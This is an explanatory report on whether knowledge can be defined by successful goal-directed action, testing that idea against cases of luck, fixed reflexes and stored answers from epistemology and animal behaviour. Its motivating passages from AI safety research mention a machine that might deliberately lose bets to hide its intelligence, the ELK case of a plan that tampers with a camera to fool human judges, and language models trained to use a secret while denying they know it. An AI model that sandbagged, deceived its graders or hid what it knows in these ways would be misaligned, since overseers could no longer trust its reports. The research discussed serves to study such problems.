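# Success by luck, reflex or lookup table as counterexamples to defining knowledge by successful action

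## Defining knowledge by what it lets a system do

Under an action-based definition of knowledge, a system knows a fact when that knowledge shows in effective, goal-directed action. The system can be a person, an animal, a program or a machine, and part of the definition's appeal is that an observer can apply it without first settling whether the system has a mind. The obvious objection is that systems sometimes reach their goals for reasons that seem to have little to do with knowledge. A system may get lucky, have a built-in response that happens to suit its surroundings, or look up the right answer in a stored list. No single text works through whether such cases refute the definition, or what would have to be added to repair it. The definition and the motive for wanting one come from AI safety research, and most of the candidate repairs come from epistemology, the branch of philosophy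 that studies knowledge.

### Why anyone wants a definition for artifacts

The usual way to find out what people know is to ask them. This is impossible with a rock or a video recorder, and may be unreliable with a trained neural network. In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Alex Flint asks how to test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system. He wanted an answer in terms of physics that would distinguish an artifact bearing instructions for advanced technology from an ordinary rock.

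Flint illustrates the practical worry behind this with a robot vacuum cleaner. In comments under the first post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint wrote that discovering sophisticated knowledge of human psychology in the vacuum might be a reason to switch it off. A vacuum that had merely recorded some videos of people would be less alarming, even if the videos held all the raw data needed to build that knowledge. The important difference therefore cannot be the quantity of stored information. Flint called the missing ingredient "action-readiness". Flint did not expect to settle the matter by questioning the machine or offering it bets, since a deceptive machine might lose money now to look less intelligent than it is.

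A second version of the worry is closer to how engineers train current systems. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including what its ordinary outputs do not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explain it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera feed so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure then looks through many such sequences for one whose forecast looks good to human judges. The judges see the same video whether the plan keeps the diamond safe or tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken it.

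Christiano and colleagues find it natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because it could hardly have forecast the false picture correctly without taking the tampering into account. Here they infer knowledge from success at a difficult forecast. They admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge, and they judge cases not by this inference alone but by a list of informal criteria, some of which concern the computation inside the model.

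Training the model to answer questions truthfully may not work, because people can only grade answers in cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports what it believes gets the same grades as one that reports what a human grader would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when the video fools the grader, which is when the answer matters. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest with awards of up to $50,000, called the problem unsolved in the worst case, meaning that ARC could describe a situation that would defeat every training method it had thought of. ARC also suspected that better training data would not be enough and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure.

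Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a result in that direction. They represent what an agent believes as a causal model, M, of its environment. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest when y is the agent's own best guess, that is, when

Pr_M(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_M(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

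for every alternative y′. Now suppose the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations outside it. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may then produce the one that imitates the grader, however good the feedback was. The theorem leaves the prior question where it stood, though. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs take the form of a causal model, and they remark that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge. A developer who wants to find out whether a particular network has the fact about the camera still needs an account of what having it would consist in.

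Researchers can already build models whose statements don't match their behavior. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes language models that Cywiński and colleagues trained in 2025 to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying that they know it when asked directly. The denials are worthless as evidence, but it is reasonable to credit these models with knowing the secret because they use it.

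### Bare success

Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) sets out the proposal that knowledge is whatever precipitates effective goal-directed action, so an observer who sees such action can conclude that knowledge is present. Flint came to this proposal after trying definitions based on a correspondence between one part of the world and another. Resemblance failed because a map stored in computer memory as zeros and ones looks nothing like the coastline it represents. Mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, failed because even a rock has a lot of it, from the traces photons leave on its surface. A definition by action avoids both problems. The map's format doesn't matter as long as a helmsman can steer by it, and the rock doesn't count as having knowledge because its traces don't lead to goal-directed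 action.

In one of Flint's examples, a computer must send a message to a satellite and has only enough power to transmit once. It listens for the satellite's signals, combines many noisy observations to estimate the satellite's position, and then transmits. If the message gets through, it seems fair to conclude that the computer had found out where the satellite was.

Flint goes on to propose something stricter, the kidnapping test, which compares a system's performance after a sudden move to a new environment with what it would have achieved by starting there. The unrefined idea is worth isolating first, because it is what people tend to rely on when they infer knowledge from results. Flint leaves it in prose. For a system S, a goal G, an action A and a fact F, one can write it as follows:

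> **Bare success.** S knows F if
> 1. S has the goal G;
> 2. S does A, and A brings about G;
> 3. F is what makes A, rather than some other action open to S, the one that brings about G.

The third clause adds to what Flint wrote. Without it, the schema would not settle which fact a success is evidence of knowing. Someone who opens a safe at the first attempt gets credit for knowing the combination, because the combination determined which numbers to dial. They get no credit for knowing that the hinges were sound, because although the safe could not have opened without sound hinges, the hinges had no bearing on which numbers to dial.

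The schema makes knowledge relative to a goal, as Flint accepted in discussion, so it needs an independent way to specify the goal. More importantly, it includes no condition on why S did A. The third clause relates the action to the world and leaves out the workings of S. This omission lets an observer apply the schema to an unfamiliar machine, but it also means that success by luck, reflex or lookup table can count as knowledge.

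Flint's own objection is that knowledge seems possible without action. Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks and nobody ever acts on the map. Knowledge seems to have accumulated on board anyway. The vacuum raises the same difficulty, since Flint would worry about its model of human psychology whether or not the vacuum acted on it. These cases challenge the claim that action is necessary for knowledge, but bare success holds only that effective action is sufficient. Luck, reflexes and stored answers challenge that sufficiency claim because they look like effective action with no knowledge behind it.

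### Plato's traveller and Ramsey's chicken

The idea that someone might act successfully without knowledge is at least as old as Plato's *Meno*. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in Thessaly, and guides others there. A second man has never made the journey and does not know the way, but he has a correct opinion about which road it is. Socrates argues that the second man is just as good a guide. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always hit on the right way, while the man with right opinion will only sometimes do so. Socrates replies that as long as the man's opinion is right, his guidance will be right too.

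Socrates still insists that knowledge differs from true opinion, and says the difference is that knowledge lasts better. He compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless their owner tied them down. Reasoning about causes ties an opinion down and turns it into knowledge. So Plato accepts that knowledge leads to right action but denies that right action implies knowledge. Later, Socrates says that statesmen, whom he compares to soothsayers, succeed in many great deeds without understanding. He sets chance aside, however, because what happens by chance does not happen through human guidance. His discussion therefore does not cover a guide who picks the road to Larissa by tossing a coin.

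Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, tied belief to success much more tightly in "Facts and Propositions" (1927), a paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Frank Ramsey* traces to his reading of the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Ramsey's example is a chicken that has had bad experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar and now avoids that sort. Saying that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous can mean no more than that it avoids them because of those experiences. The belief is about poison, not colour or size, because avoiding the caterpillars is useful exactly when they are poisonous. In general, the content of a belief is the condition under which acting on it succeeds.

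Ramsey's idea resembles the third clause of bare success, because both derive a fact from the conditions under which an action works. But Ramsey's idea is an account of what a belief is about. If a creature acts on a belief and succeeds, it follows at most that the belief was true, and Plato's second traveller had a true belief. Bare success moves from truth to knowledge without justification. It also assumes that there was a belief. Even Ramsey's chicken avoids the caterpillars because of what happened to it before, but the schema does not require S's past to explain what S does.

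Hetherington's *Knowledge as Potential for Action* defends the bolder view that all knowledge of facts is a form of knowing how to act. To know that 58 + 68 = 126 is to have a bundle of abilities, such as being able to calculate the sum, accept it and assert it, and these abilities need not rest on a lasting belief. The view still requires more than bare success. One success does not establish an ability, since a beginner can hit a bullseye by luck with their first dart. A person can also have an ability without using it, so the view can credit the mapmaker on the doomed ship with knowledge.

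### Other ways things could have gone

Meno objected because he suspected that the man with right opinion, though right on this trip, might have been wrong, or might be wrong next time. Philosophers usually state such suspicions in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one of them. In another, everything is much the same except that it rained in Larissa this morning, along with whatever else had to differ for that to happen.

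A possible world is close to the actual one if it differs from it only a little. If a coin landed heads, a world where it landed tails is very close, since a slightly different flick of the thumb would have been enough, while a world without gravity is very far away. Between these extremes, closeness is a matter of judgement, and reasonable people can disagree about which changes count as large. The notion is still clear enough to give meaning to claims about what would have happened. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true, roughly, when the match lights in the closest worlds where she strikes it.

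If knowledge is defined by success alone, only what actually happened matters. If S did A and A worked, then S knew, regardless of what would have happened if a coin toss had come out differently.

### Four drivers at a fork

An example invented for this report shows how much this definition counts as knowledge. Four drivers in identical carts travel to a depot today. A driver is whatever steers the cart, either a person or a control program. The road forks, and the depot is on the left branch, where it has been for ten years. An accurate sign at the fork shows the way with an arrow.

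The guesser tosses a coin, with heads for left and tails for right. Today it lands heads.

The fixed driver turns left. It turns left at every fork, and it does not look at signs.

The table driver carries stored photographs of signs, each paired with a turn. It compares the sign in front of it with the photographs until it finds a match, then makes the paired turn. Today's sign matches a photograph paired with "left". The table driver never works out what an arrow is or which way this one points.

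The sign reader finds the arrow, works out which way it points and takes the road it indicates. It can do the same with an arrow of any shape or colour on a sign it has never encountered.

All four carts arrive. An observer at the depot gate would see no difference between them, and the schema uses no more information than that observer has. The goal G is to reach the depot, the action A is turning left, and the fact F is that the depot is on the left road. Each driver had the goal, turned left and reached the depot, and left was the right way to turn because of where the depot is. If success alone is enough for knowledge, then the guesser, the fixed driver, the table driver and the sign reader all know where the depot is.

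## Success by coincidence

The guesser at the fork supplies a short argument against bare success:

1. The guesser turned left and reached the depot, which was its goal.
2. It did so by coincidence, because the coin that chose the turn had no connection with where the depot is.
3. A system that succeeds by coincidence does not, on the strength of that success, know the fact that made its action work.
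4. So success is not sufficient for knowledge.

The example makes the first two premises true, so the argument depends on the third, which denies only that the lucky success supplies the knowledge. A driver who has used the road for years might, out of boredom, flip a coin one morning to choose which way to go. That arrival would also be a coincidence, but the driver would still know where the depot is from earlier trips. The guesser has no other source for that knowledge.

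Most epistemologists would readily accept the premise, at least for beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a card player who guesses that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts because he is fond of jacks. He happens to be right, but he certainly didn't know. In an action, luck can also determine whether the belief behind it is true, or whether the system acquired the evidence or machinery it relies on. Only luck in acquiring evidence or machinery seems compatible with knowledge.

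### Lucky truths and lucky evidence

Philosophers once commonly took knowledge to be justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) refuted this. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks Barcelona at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know it, because it is true only because of where Brown is, and Smith has no evidence about that.

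Nobody in that case acts on the belief, but someone could in a version set at the fork. Suppose that a lorry knocked the sign over last night, and a passer-by who had never heard of the depot stood it up again facing a random way. It happens to point left. The sign reader interprets the arrow correctly, has every reason to trust it, turns left and arrives. An obvious repair to defining knowledge by success alone would require S to act on a justified true belief. If the sign reader is a person, this driver meets that requirement, so the repaired definition still counts the coincidental success as knowledge.

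By contrast, a bank teller looks up just as a robber's mask slips and sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see this, but now knows who the robber is. Mylan Engel used this case in 1992 to separate two kinds of luck. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, S is *evidentially* lucky if S has the evidence by luck but, given that evidence, it is not luck that S's belief is true. S is *veritically* lucky if, even given the evidence, it is luck that the belief is true. Engel argues that only veritic luck rules out knowledge. Smith and the driver who trusts the re-erected sign both have veritic luck. The guesser is in a similar position, but with an action instead of a belief, because it was luck that it chose correctly, given how it chose.

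Engel's definitions concern evidence, so applying them to a machine means substituting its mechanism for the evidence. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that engineers usually set at random and then adjust in training. Suppose that, against enormous odds, one random setting produces a network that can read an arrow of any shape or colour before any training. Given those weights, it is no accident that the network turns the right way, because its turn depends on the arrow. It resembles the teller more than the guesser, and its unlikely origin seems a poor reason to deny that it knows which way the sign points.

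Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment (1987) challenges that verdict. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, which moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that the replica has no thoughts. It can't recognize his friends, for example, because it has never met them. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, reaches the same conclusion, mainly because Swampman has no evolutionary history. No organ in its head is an adaptation for forming beliefs, so nothing determines whether it is using its brain correctly. She writes that thinking is no more the brain's function than any other use it might have, such as making good soup for a cannibal.

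Neither objection is about luck. If engineers had built the replica on purpose, it still would never have met Davidson's friends. And if Swampman has no intentions, as Millikan holds, he presumably has no goals either, so he would fail the first clause of bare success and could not be a counterexample to it.

Many philosophers have the opposite intuition, which *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* labels "Swampman intuitionism": a randomly formed duplicate of a human would have states with content, just as the original did. Even if they are right, Swampman doesn't seem to know everything that Davidson knew. If Davidson remembered that the depot was on the left, Swampman has the same apparent memory, and it is true, but the depot played no part in causing it. What Swampman reads off the sign an hour later has a better claim to be knowledge, because his eyes are now responding to the sign. Random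 weights might likewise give a network a working way of reading signs, or they might give it only a record that the depot is on the left, in which case the network has never found anything out.

This line is not sharp, as Baumann's cases in *No Luck With Knowledge?* show. A woman looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and sets her watch by it. Two minutes later she reads the time off her watch. Anyone who denies that the stopped clock gave her knowledge will probably deny that the watch does. But if the watch is a Swiss one that needs no setting for decades, and she reads it a year later, Baumann thinks most people would grant that she knows the time, although the original luck is still there. Baumann concludes that some knowledge is lucky.

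The watch keeps good time but was set correctly by luck, so it falls somewhere between Swampman's eyesight and his false memory. Baumann suspects that the verdict shifts because the stopped clock stands out in the short version and the excellent watch in the long one. If so, whether she knows depends partly on what the person describing the case focuses on. That would be awkward for Flint, who wanted an answer in terms of physics.

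### Whether knowing how tolerates luck

So far this section has discussed knowledge of facts. A defender of an action-based definition might say that practical knowledge, or knowing how to do something, is more relevant. Some philosophers think a person can have practical knowledge despite luck that would rule out knowledge of facts.

Much of the dispute is about an example from Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001). Bob is learning to fly in a simulator. His instructor, Henry, is a malicious impostor who has put a randomizing device in the controls and intends to give bad advice. By chance the device changes nothing, and through incompetence Henry gives exactly the advice a proper instructor would have given. Bob passes the course but has not yet flown a real plane. Stanley and Williamson say that there is a good sense in which he does not know how to fly. They need this result because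 their theory treats knowing how as a kind of knowledge of facts.

Ted Poston disagreed in 2009, in a passage that Carter and Pritchard quote in *Knowledge-How and Epistemic Luck*. He argued that Bob would fly as well as people who had taken a normal course, and could explain just as well what to do in situations he had not yet met. Yuri Cath's Lucky Light Bulb case (2011) supports Poston. Charlie, who knows almost nothing about light bulbs, looks up how to change one in a manual whose disgruntled author has filled it with false instructions. In the one copy Charlie reads, a computer error at the printers has replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that, by coincidence, is clear and accurate. Cath judged that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but does not know that the method in the book is a way to do it.

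In *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*, Cath (2014) still holds that Bob knows how to fly, arguing that people know how to do whatever they can do intentionally. In the air, Bob would steer round obstacles and begin each phase of the flight at the right moment, just as a properly trained pilot would, so it is hard to deny that he would be flying intentionally. Stanley replies that Bob would be flying intentionally without knowing how. He draws on Kieran Setiya's case of someone who, trying to defuse a bomb, cuts the red wire with no idea what it does and stops the timer. Setiya holds that this person defuses the bomb intentionally without knowing how. Cath objects that Bob has a justified true belief about how to fly, whereas the person defusing the bomb thinks only that cutting the red wire might work.

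Cath's objection also shows that the dispute can do little to help the guesser. Bob and Charlie were lucky in their teaching, but they gained an ability that will still work tomorrow. The guesser is like the person cutting the wire. It gained nothing today that will help at the next fork, so it has no ability to find depots, even on the most tolerant account of know-how.

Stanley also argued that the intuition about Charlie proves too much. If a lucky misprint had given Charlie the right place to buy a bulb, people would be just as willing to say that he knew where to buy one, and Stanley takes knowing where to be knowledge of a fact. Carter and Pritchard respond by distinguishing two kinds of luck in Gettier cases. *Intervening* luck comes between a person's thinking and the truth, as when someone mistakes a big hairy dog for a sheep while a real sheep is hidden behind it. With *environmental*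 luck, nothing comes between them. The person is looking at a real sheep, but the field is full of convincing fakes and they could easily have looked at one of those instead.

Carter and Pritchard hold that intervening luck and environmental luck both rule out knowledge of facts, since in either case the person could easily have been wrong. But they think know-how is compatible with environmental luck. This only partly supports Cath, because a printer's error that happens to produce good instructions looks like intervening luck.

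### What people say about lucky agents

Two groups have tested these intuitions on larger samples. Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd (2019), in *Knowledge-how, Understanding-why and Epistemic Luck*, recruited people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and philosophy blogs. The 448 people who remained after exclusions each read one of eight short stories and rated statements about it from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). In one of the four stories about know-how, pranksters have replaced every copy of a library's home repair manual with a fake, except the one that Charlie happens to pick up. In the matching control story, all the copies are good.

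Luck raised the average rating for "knows how" from 4.93 to 5.80 in Charlie's case and from 4.41 to 5.16 in the second pair of stories. The researchers call this almost inexplicable. Ratings of whether Charlie knew that the method was correct were lower with luck (5.34) than without it (5.83), but the difference was not statistically significant. Across both pairs of stories, luck lowered ratings of knowledge of the fact mainly among people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, from 5.85 to 4.40. Everyone else's ratings barely differed (5.87 without luck and 5.78 with it).

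Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, found nearly the opposite for know-how. They ran five studies in which 1,109 participants gave ratings on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first, Alvin wants to congratulate whichever colleague won a promotion. He is wrong about who won and about whose email address he has, but the two mistakes cancel out. In other studies, a man who hates cruises hopes to lose a lottery for one, a desert guide follows a mirage and finds hidden water in the same direction, and a spy who must send a signal at exactly 4 pm relies on a clock that stopped at 4 pm the day before. The table gives the average ratings for the control story, then the lucky one.

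| Story (participants) | Knows the fact | Knows how | Acted intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mistakes that cancel out (478) | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Losing a lottery (157) | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Mirage (159) | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Stopped clock (157) | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
| Stopped clock, question reworded (158) | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

The first stopped-clock study was the only one in which luck had no significant effect on know-how. Pavese and colleagues suspected that people had taken "knows how to send the signal at exactly 4pm" to mean what the spy can usually do. When the researchers asked about that Tuesday and that device, the rating fell, but only to 31.

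The two sets of results clash less than the averages suggest. The library of fakes is a case of environmental luck, and other experiments have found people fairly willing to grant knowledge in such cases. Pavese and colleagues add that most participants in the library study thought Charlie knew the fact as well, so the story may not contain the kind of luck that matters. That criticism is weaker against the trained philosophers, who rated him lower on knowledge of the fact but not on know-how. The stopped clock also gives Carter and Pritchard some support, since even after the rewording people agreed that the spy knew how to send the signal on time and disagreed that she knew what time it was. Across both sets, people seem to grant know-how when the person has a method that would normally work. They grant it far less in the lottery and the desert, where there is no such method.

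A defender of the definition could also appeal to the column on intentional action. An action-based definition requires effective, *goal-directed* action, and people are reluctant to say that lucky agents brought about their goals intentionally, so perhaps the guesser's arrival is not the right sort of success. This may be correct, but the defender then concedes the third premise by including a condition against luck in the meaning of "action". The data also don't show that people withhold the word "intentionally" because the agent lacks knowledge. In the first study, about three quarters of luck's effect on ratings of intentional action remained after the researchers controlled for ratings of knowledge and know-how.

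### Ten forks in a row

A more practical reply is that nobody would credit a system with knowledge after a single success, and that luck runs out. Let the guesser face ten forks, tossing the coin at each. Whatever the right turns are, the probability of getting all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Whether an observer can rule out guessing after seeing ten correct turns depends on how many guessers there are. Among 1,024 guessers, each with a 1/1,024 chance of a perfect record, the expected number with a perfect record is 1, and the probability that at least one has it is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 63%. Suppose a single sign reader that never makes a mistake joins them, and one of the 1,025 drivers is picked at random. If that driver has a perfect record after ten forks, the odds that it is the sign reader are even. If its record is still perfect after twenty forks, the odds are 1,024 to 1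 in favor of the sign reader.

Repetition can therefore make the evidence as strong as anyone likes, but it does not rescue the definition. A driver could, though improbably, guess correctly twenty times, and a version of bare success that required twenty successes would then credit it with knowing where to turn at every fork. Its chance of getting the twenty-first right would still be one half, as it would be if someone moved it to another road, as in Flint's kidnapping test. The sign reader, by contrast, would get the next turn right. Epistemologists try to capture that difference with a condition called safety, which requires that the system could not easily have gone wrong.

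The problem of the lucky survivor arises when someone tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best record. That record is much weaker evidence about the candidate than it would be if no others had been tried.

### A dot in the right place

Not everyone accepts that chance excludes knowledge. In a comment under Flint's first post, Chloe Thompson proposed measuring the knowledge that an object in state *r* holds about a fact *x* by

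K(x) − K(x | r),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*, and K(x | r) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given *r* as input. The more an object shortens the program, the more it knows. If someone puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to match the position of a hidden object, the map scores as well as if a surveyor had drawn it. Thompson welcomed this. It would allow people to say whether an inscribed rock from outer space contains knowledge without finding out how the inscription got there. Thompson soon had doubts about the measure, because it ignores how much computation it takes to extract the answer, but these doubts had nothing to do with the dot.

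Thompson is right about what the dot is useful for, since a crew that steers by it will arrive. Likewise, Flint's reason for switching off a vacuum cleaner with an accurate model of human psychology would apply just as well if a freak error had produced the model. But this doesn't give the crew a reason to trust the dot. Suppose someone prints 1,024 maps, each divided into 1,024 squares, and puts a dot in a random square on each. On average one map will be right, and Thompson's formula will give it a high score, but its owner has no more reason to sail by it than the other owners have to sail by theirs. Thompson's answer may satisfy an observer who wants to know what an object could help someone do, but it is a worse answer to the question of whether the crew, or the map, knows where anything is.

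### The burglar who stays all night

Knowledge may also matter for a reason unrelated to trust. In *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Pavese doubts that intuitions about cases will settle the dispute over know-how, and starts instead from what know-how explains. People value a surgeon's know-how because it explains the surgeon's successes, and Pavese argues that it must therefore exclude luck in much the way that knowledge of facts does. Williamson made a related argument about knowledge of facts in 2000. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of knowledge* reports his view that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief, which recalls Socrates' remark about tying opinions down.

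In Williamson's example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although the risk of being caught grows with every hour. He stays because he knew when he broke in that there was a diamond in the house. Williamson thinks this explains his staying better than saying only that he had a true belief about the diamond. He might have believed there was a diamond in the house only because someone had told him, wrongly, that there was one under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. His belief would then have been true by luck, and after finding nothing under the bed, he would probably have given up the belief and gone home without the diamond.

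Critics answer that a fuller account of the burglar's beliefs explains his persistence just as well. He was confident that there was a diamond, and his confidence did not depend on any one hiding place. Williamson's explanation keeps an advantage if explanations may cite only what was true before the search began, because the burglar had not yet formed the beliefs that would keep him searching later in the night. But a stubborn hunch could also have kept him searching until dawn, and he would still have found a diamond if the house happened to contain one.

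## Success by fixed reflex

The fixed driver also turned left and reached the depot. If it had made the trip every day of the ten years the depot was on the left branch, it would have arrived every time, on about 3,650 trips, while a guesser could expect to arrive about half as often. The argument against the guesser depended on coincidence, so it does not apply here. The fixed driver succeeds because it always turns left and the depot does not move. Similarly, one of Flint's go-karts gets along its track by bumping into the walls, which works because the walls stay where they are.

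Repeated trials expose such a system only if the correct answer varies. A driver who always turns the same way will never fail at a fork where that turn is correct, but over many forks that are equally likely to need a left or a right turn, the driver would do no better than the guesser.

Doubt about whether a fixed reflex amounts to knowledge can remain even when its success involves no luck. If a factory set each driver to turn left or right at random, the match between a driver's habit and the depot's position is lucky. But suppose a haulage firm bought a hundred carts that always turn left and a hundred that always turn right, then scrapped every cart that failed to deliver. The surviving carts all turn left, and this is no accident. Yet the scrapping changed nothing inside them. If a left-turning cart did not know where the depot was when the firm bought it, it is hard to see how scrapping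 the other carts could have given it that knowledge.

### What the action responds to

People use the word "reflex" for quite different mechanisms. A cart with its steering welded to the left steers left whatever its input, whereas a fixed reflex responds to a nearby cue. For example, a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, whether or not kicking would be useful. Strictly, the fixed driver has a reflex, because it turns only when it reaches a fork. The fork triggers the turn but doesn't indicate where the depot is, since the driver would see much the same fork if the depot were on the right.

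A feedback controller responds to a running difference between a target and the present state of whatever it controls, and acts to shrink that difference. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, draws the loop with a perceptual signal, a reference signal that sets the target, an error signal and a disturbance from outside. A cart that keeps to its lane gives a simple version. Let q be its distance from the centre of the lane and r the target distance, which is zero. The cart senses q accurately, its steering moves it by G times the error, and a crosswind pushes it by d. Then

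q = G(r − q) + d, so q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

With G = 99, a gust that would have pushed the cart 100 cm off centre leaves it 1 cm off. The cart does not need to sense the wind, and it would correct for a sloping road or a soft tyre in the same way.

Such a controller arguably knows how far it is from the centre of the lane, since its steering changes whenever that distance does. But it would stay centred just as well on a road that didn't lead to the depot, so it has no claim to know where the depot is.

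### The goose and the missing egg

Animals often combine these mechanisms in one action. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), by Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, describes how a greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside its nest. The goose stretches out its neck, hooks its bill over the egg and pulls it back, moving the bill from side to side to stop the egg rolling away. When the experimenters took the egg away partway through, the goose kept drawing its bill back to the nest but stopped steering from side to side. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the sight of the egg sets off a fixed pull, which then runs to its end by itself, while the steering depends throughout on the touch of the egg.

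The trigger is not very selective either. In *The Foundations of Cognition*, Müller points readers to a video of geese treating a surprising variety of objects as eggs.

If the goose keeps pulling whether or not it still has an egg, a successful pull is poor evidence that the goose knows, halfway through, that the egg is there. The steering is better evidence, but an observer who saw only the egg arriving in the nest would have no reason to give it more weight than the pull.

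The experiment does not quite establish that the pull runs without feedback. In *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that refers readers to a 2002 paper by Marken, the visitor uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, and the demonstration then disconnects the mouse from the cursor. Both the visitor and a simulated controller continue for some time to make movements that would have kept the cursor on target. The goose may likewise be controlling the pressure of the egg against its bill, and may keep pulling because the pressure has gone. A contributor to *How Animals Communicate* also objects to the word "fixed", which the contributor thinks implies a uniformity that observers seldom see, and prefers "modal action pattern", which allows for variation around a typical form.

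### How rigid the digger wasp is

Philosophers often illustrate mindless routine with a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this once happened forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

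Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that cognitive scientists had repeated it as showing much more than the evidence supports. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who reported the forty repeats in 1879, also described a second colony whose wasps stopped repeating the routine, the first of them after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on three days, and each time she dragged her prey straight in after four to seven repeats. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although the book from which he probably took the story gives it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

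The most systematic test Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions around the nest. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten broke the loop and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons.

Even the repeated burrow visits may be less stupid than they look. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some wasps of a related genus use the visit to turn round before they seize the prey. Brockmann thought that going back in was an adaptive response to prey that can get stuck in the nest. Gerard Baerends found that a wasp of another species checks a larva and its remaining food in a single visit, then adjusts her deliveries to that nest for the rest of the day and even the next, while also looking after other nests. Yet he could make wasps of the same species repeat the burrow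 routine up to twenty times.

*Sphex* is therefore a poor stand-in for the fixed driver. Its reputation also depended on judging the whole animal by a failure in one small routine. Given how Baerends's wasps behaved, it makes more sense to ask which of an animal's actions depend on which facts.

### Mayflies on the road

Mayflies are a better case. They normally lay their eggs on water, but near a mountain stream outside Budapest, six species swarmed, mated and laid eggs on a dry asphalt road. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any she lays on asphalt die. In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) tested what attracted them by laying different materials on the road and repeatedly counting how many insects landed on a ten-centimetre square in thirty seconds. The table adds up 24 such counts for one species, *Rhithrogena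 semicolorata*, on an evening in May 1997.

| Surface | Landings | Brightness (% of foil) | Degree of polarization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 651 | 23 | 55 |
| Matt black cloth | 29 | 24 | 9 |
| Matt white cloth | 2 | 100 | 3 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 12 | 100 | 3 |

Light is polarized to the extent that its waves vibrate in one direction. Light reflected from flat water or a horizontal sheet of black plastic vibrates mainly horizontally. The black cloth was about as dark as the plastic, so darkness cannot explain the mayflies' preference. White plastic of the same material attracted almost no mayflies, so smell is an unlikely explanation too. The surfaces did not differ in temperature. When the researchers held the black sheet vertically, the mayflies ignored it.

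The mayflies recognized water only by the polarization of reflected light, and the road matched this cue very well. Light reflected from dry asphalt was 31% polarized, and from wet asphalt 51%. The road's reflection was also more uniform than the stream's, where ripples changed both the strength and the direction of the polarization from place to place.

Suppose a mayfly counts as having the goal of laying its eggs on water. When it lays them on a stream, it meets every clause of bare success, so the definition credits it with knowing that there is water below. Over a road, the same response to the same kind of light destroys its eggs. This is awkward for the definition but does not refute it, because a good enough imitation can also fool people about things they normally recognize. Where roads are rare, the reflex hardly ever goes wrong, so it may even satisfy the safety condition.

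The mayfly uses little else, and this seems more telling. Kriska and colleagues saw females touch the hard, dry asphalt several times and still lay their eggs on it.

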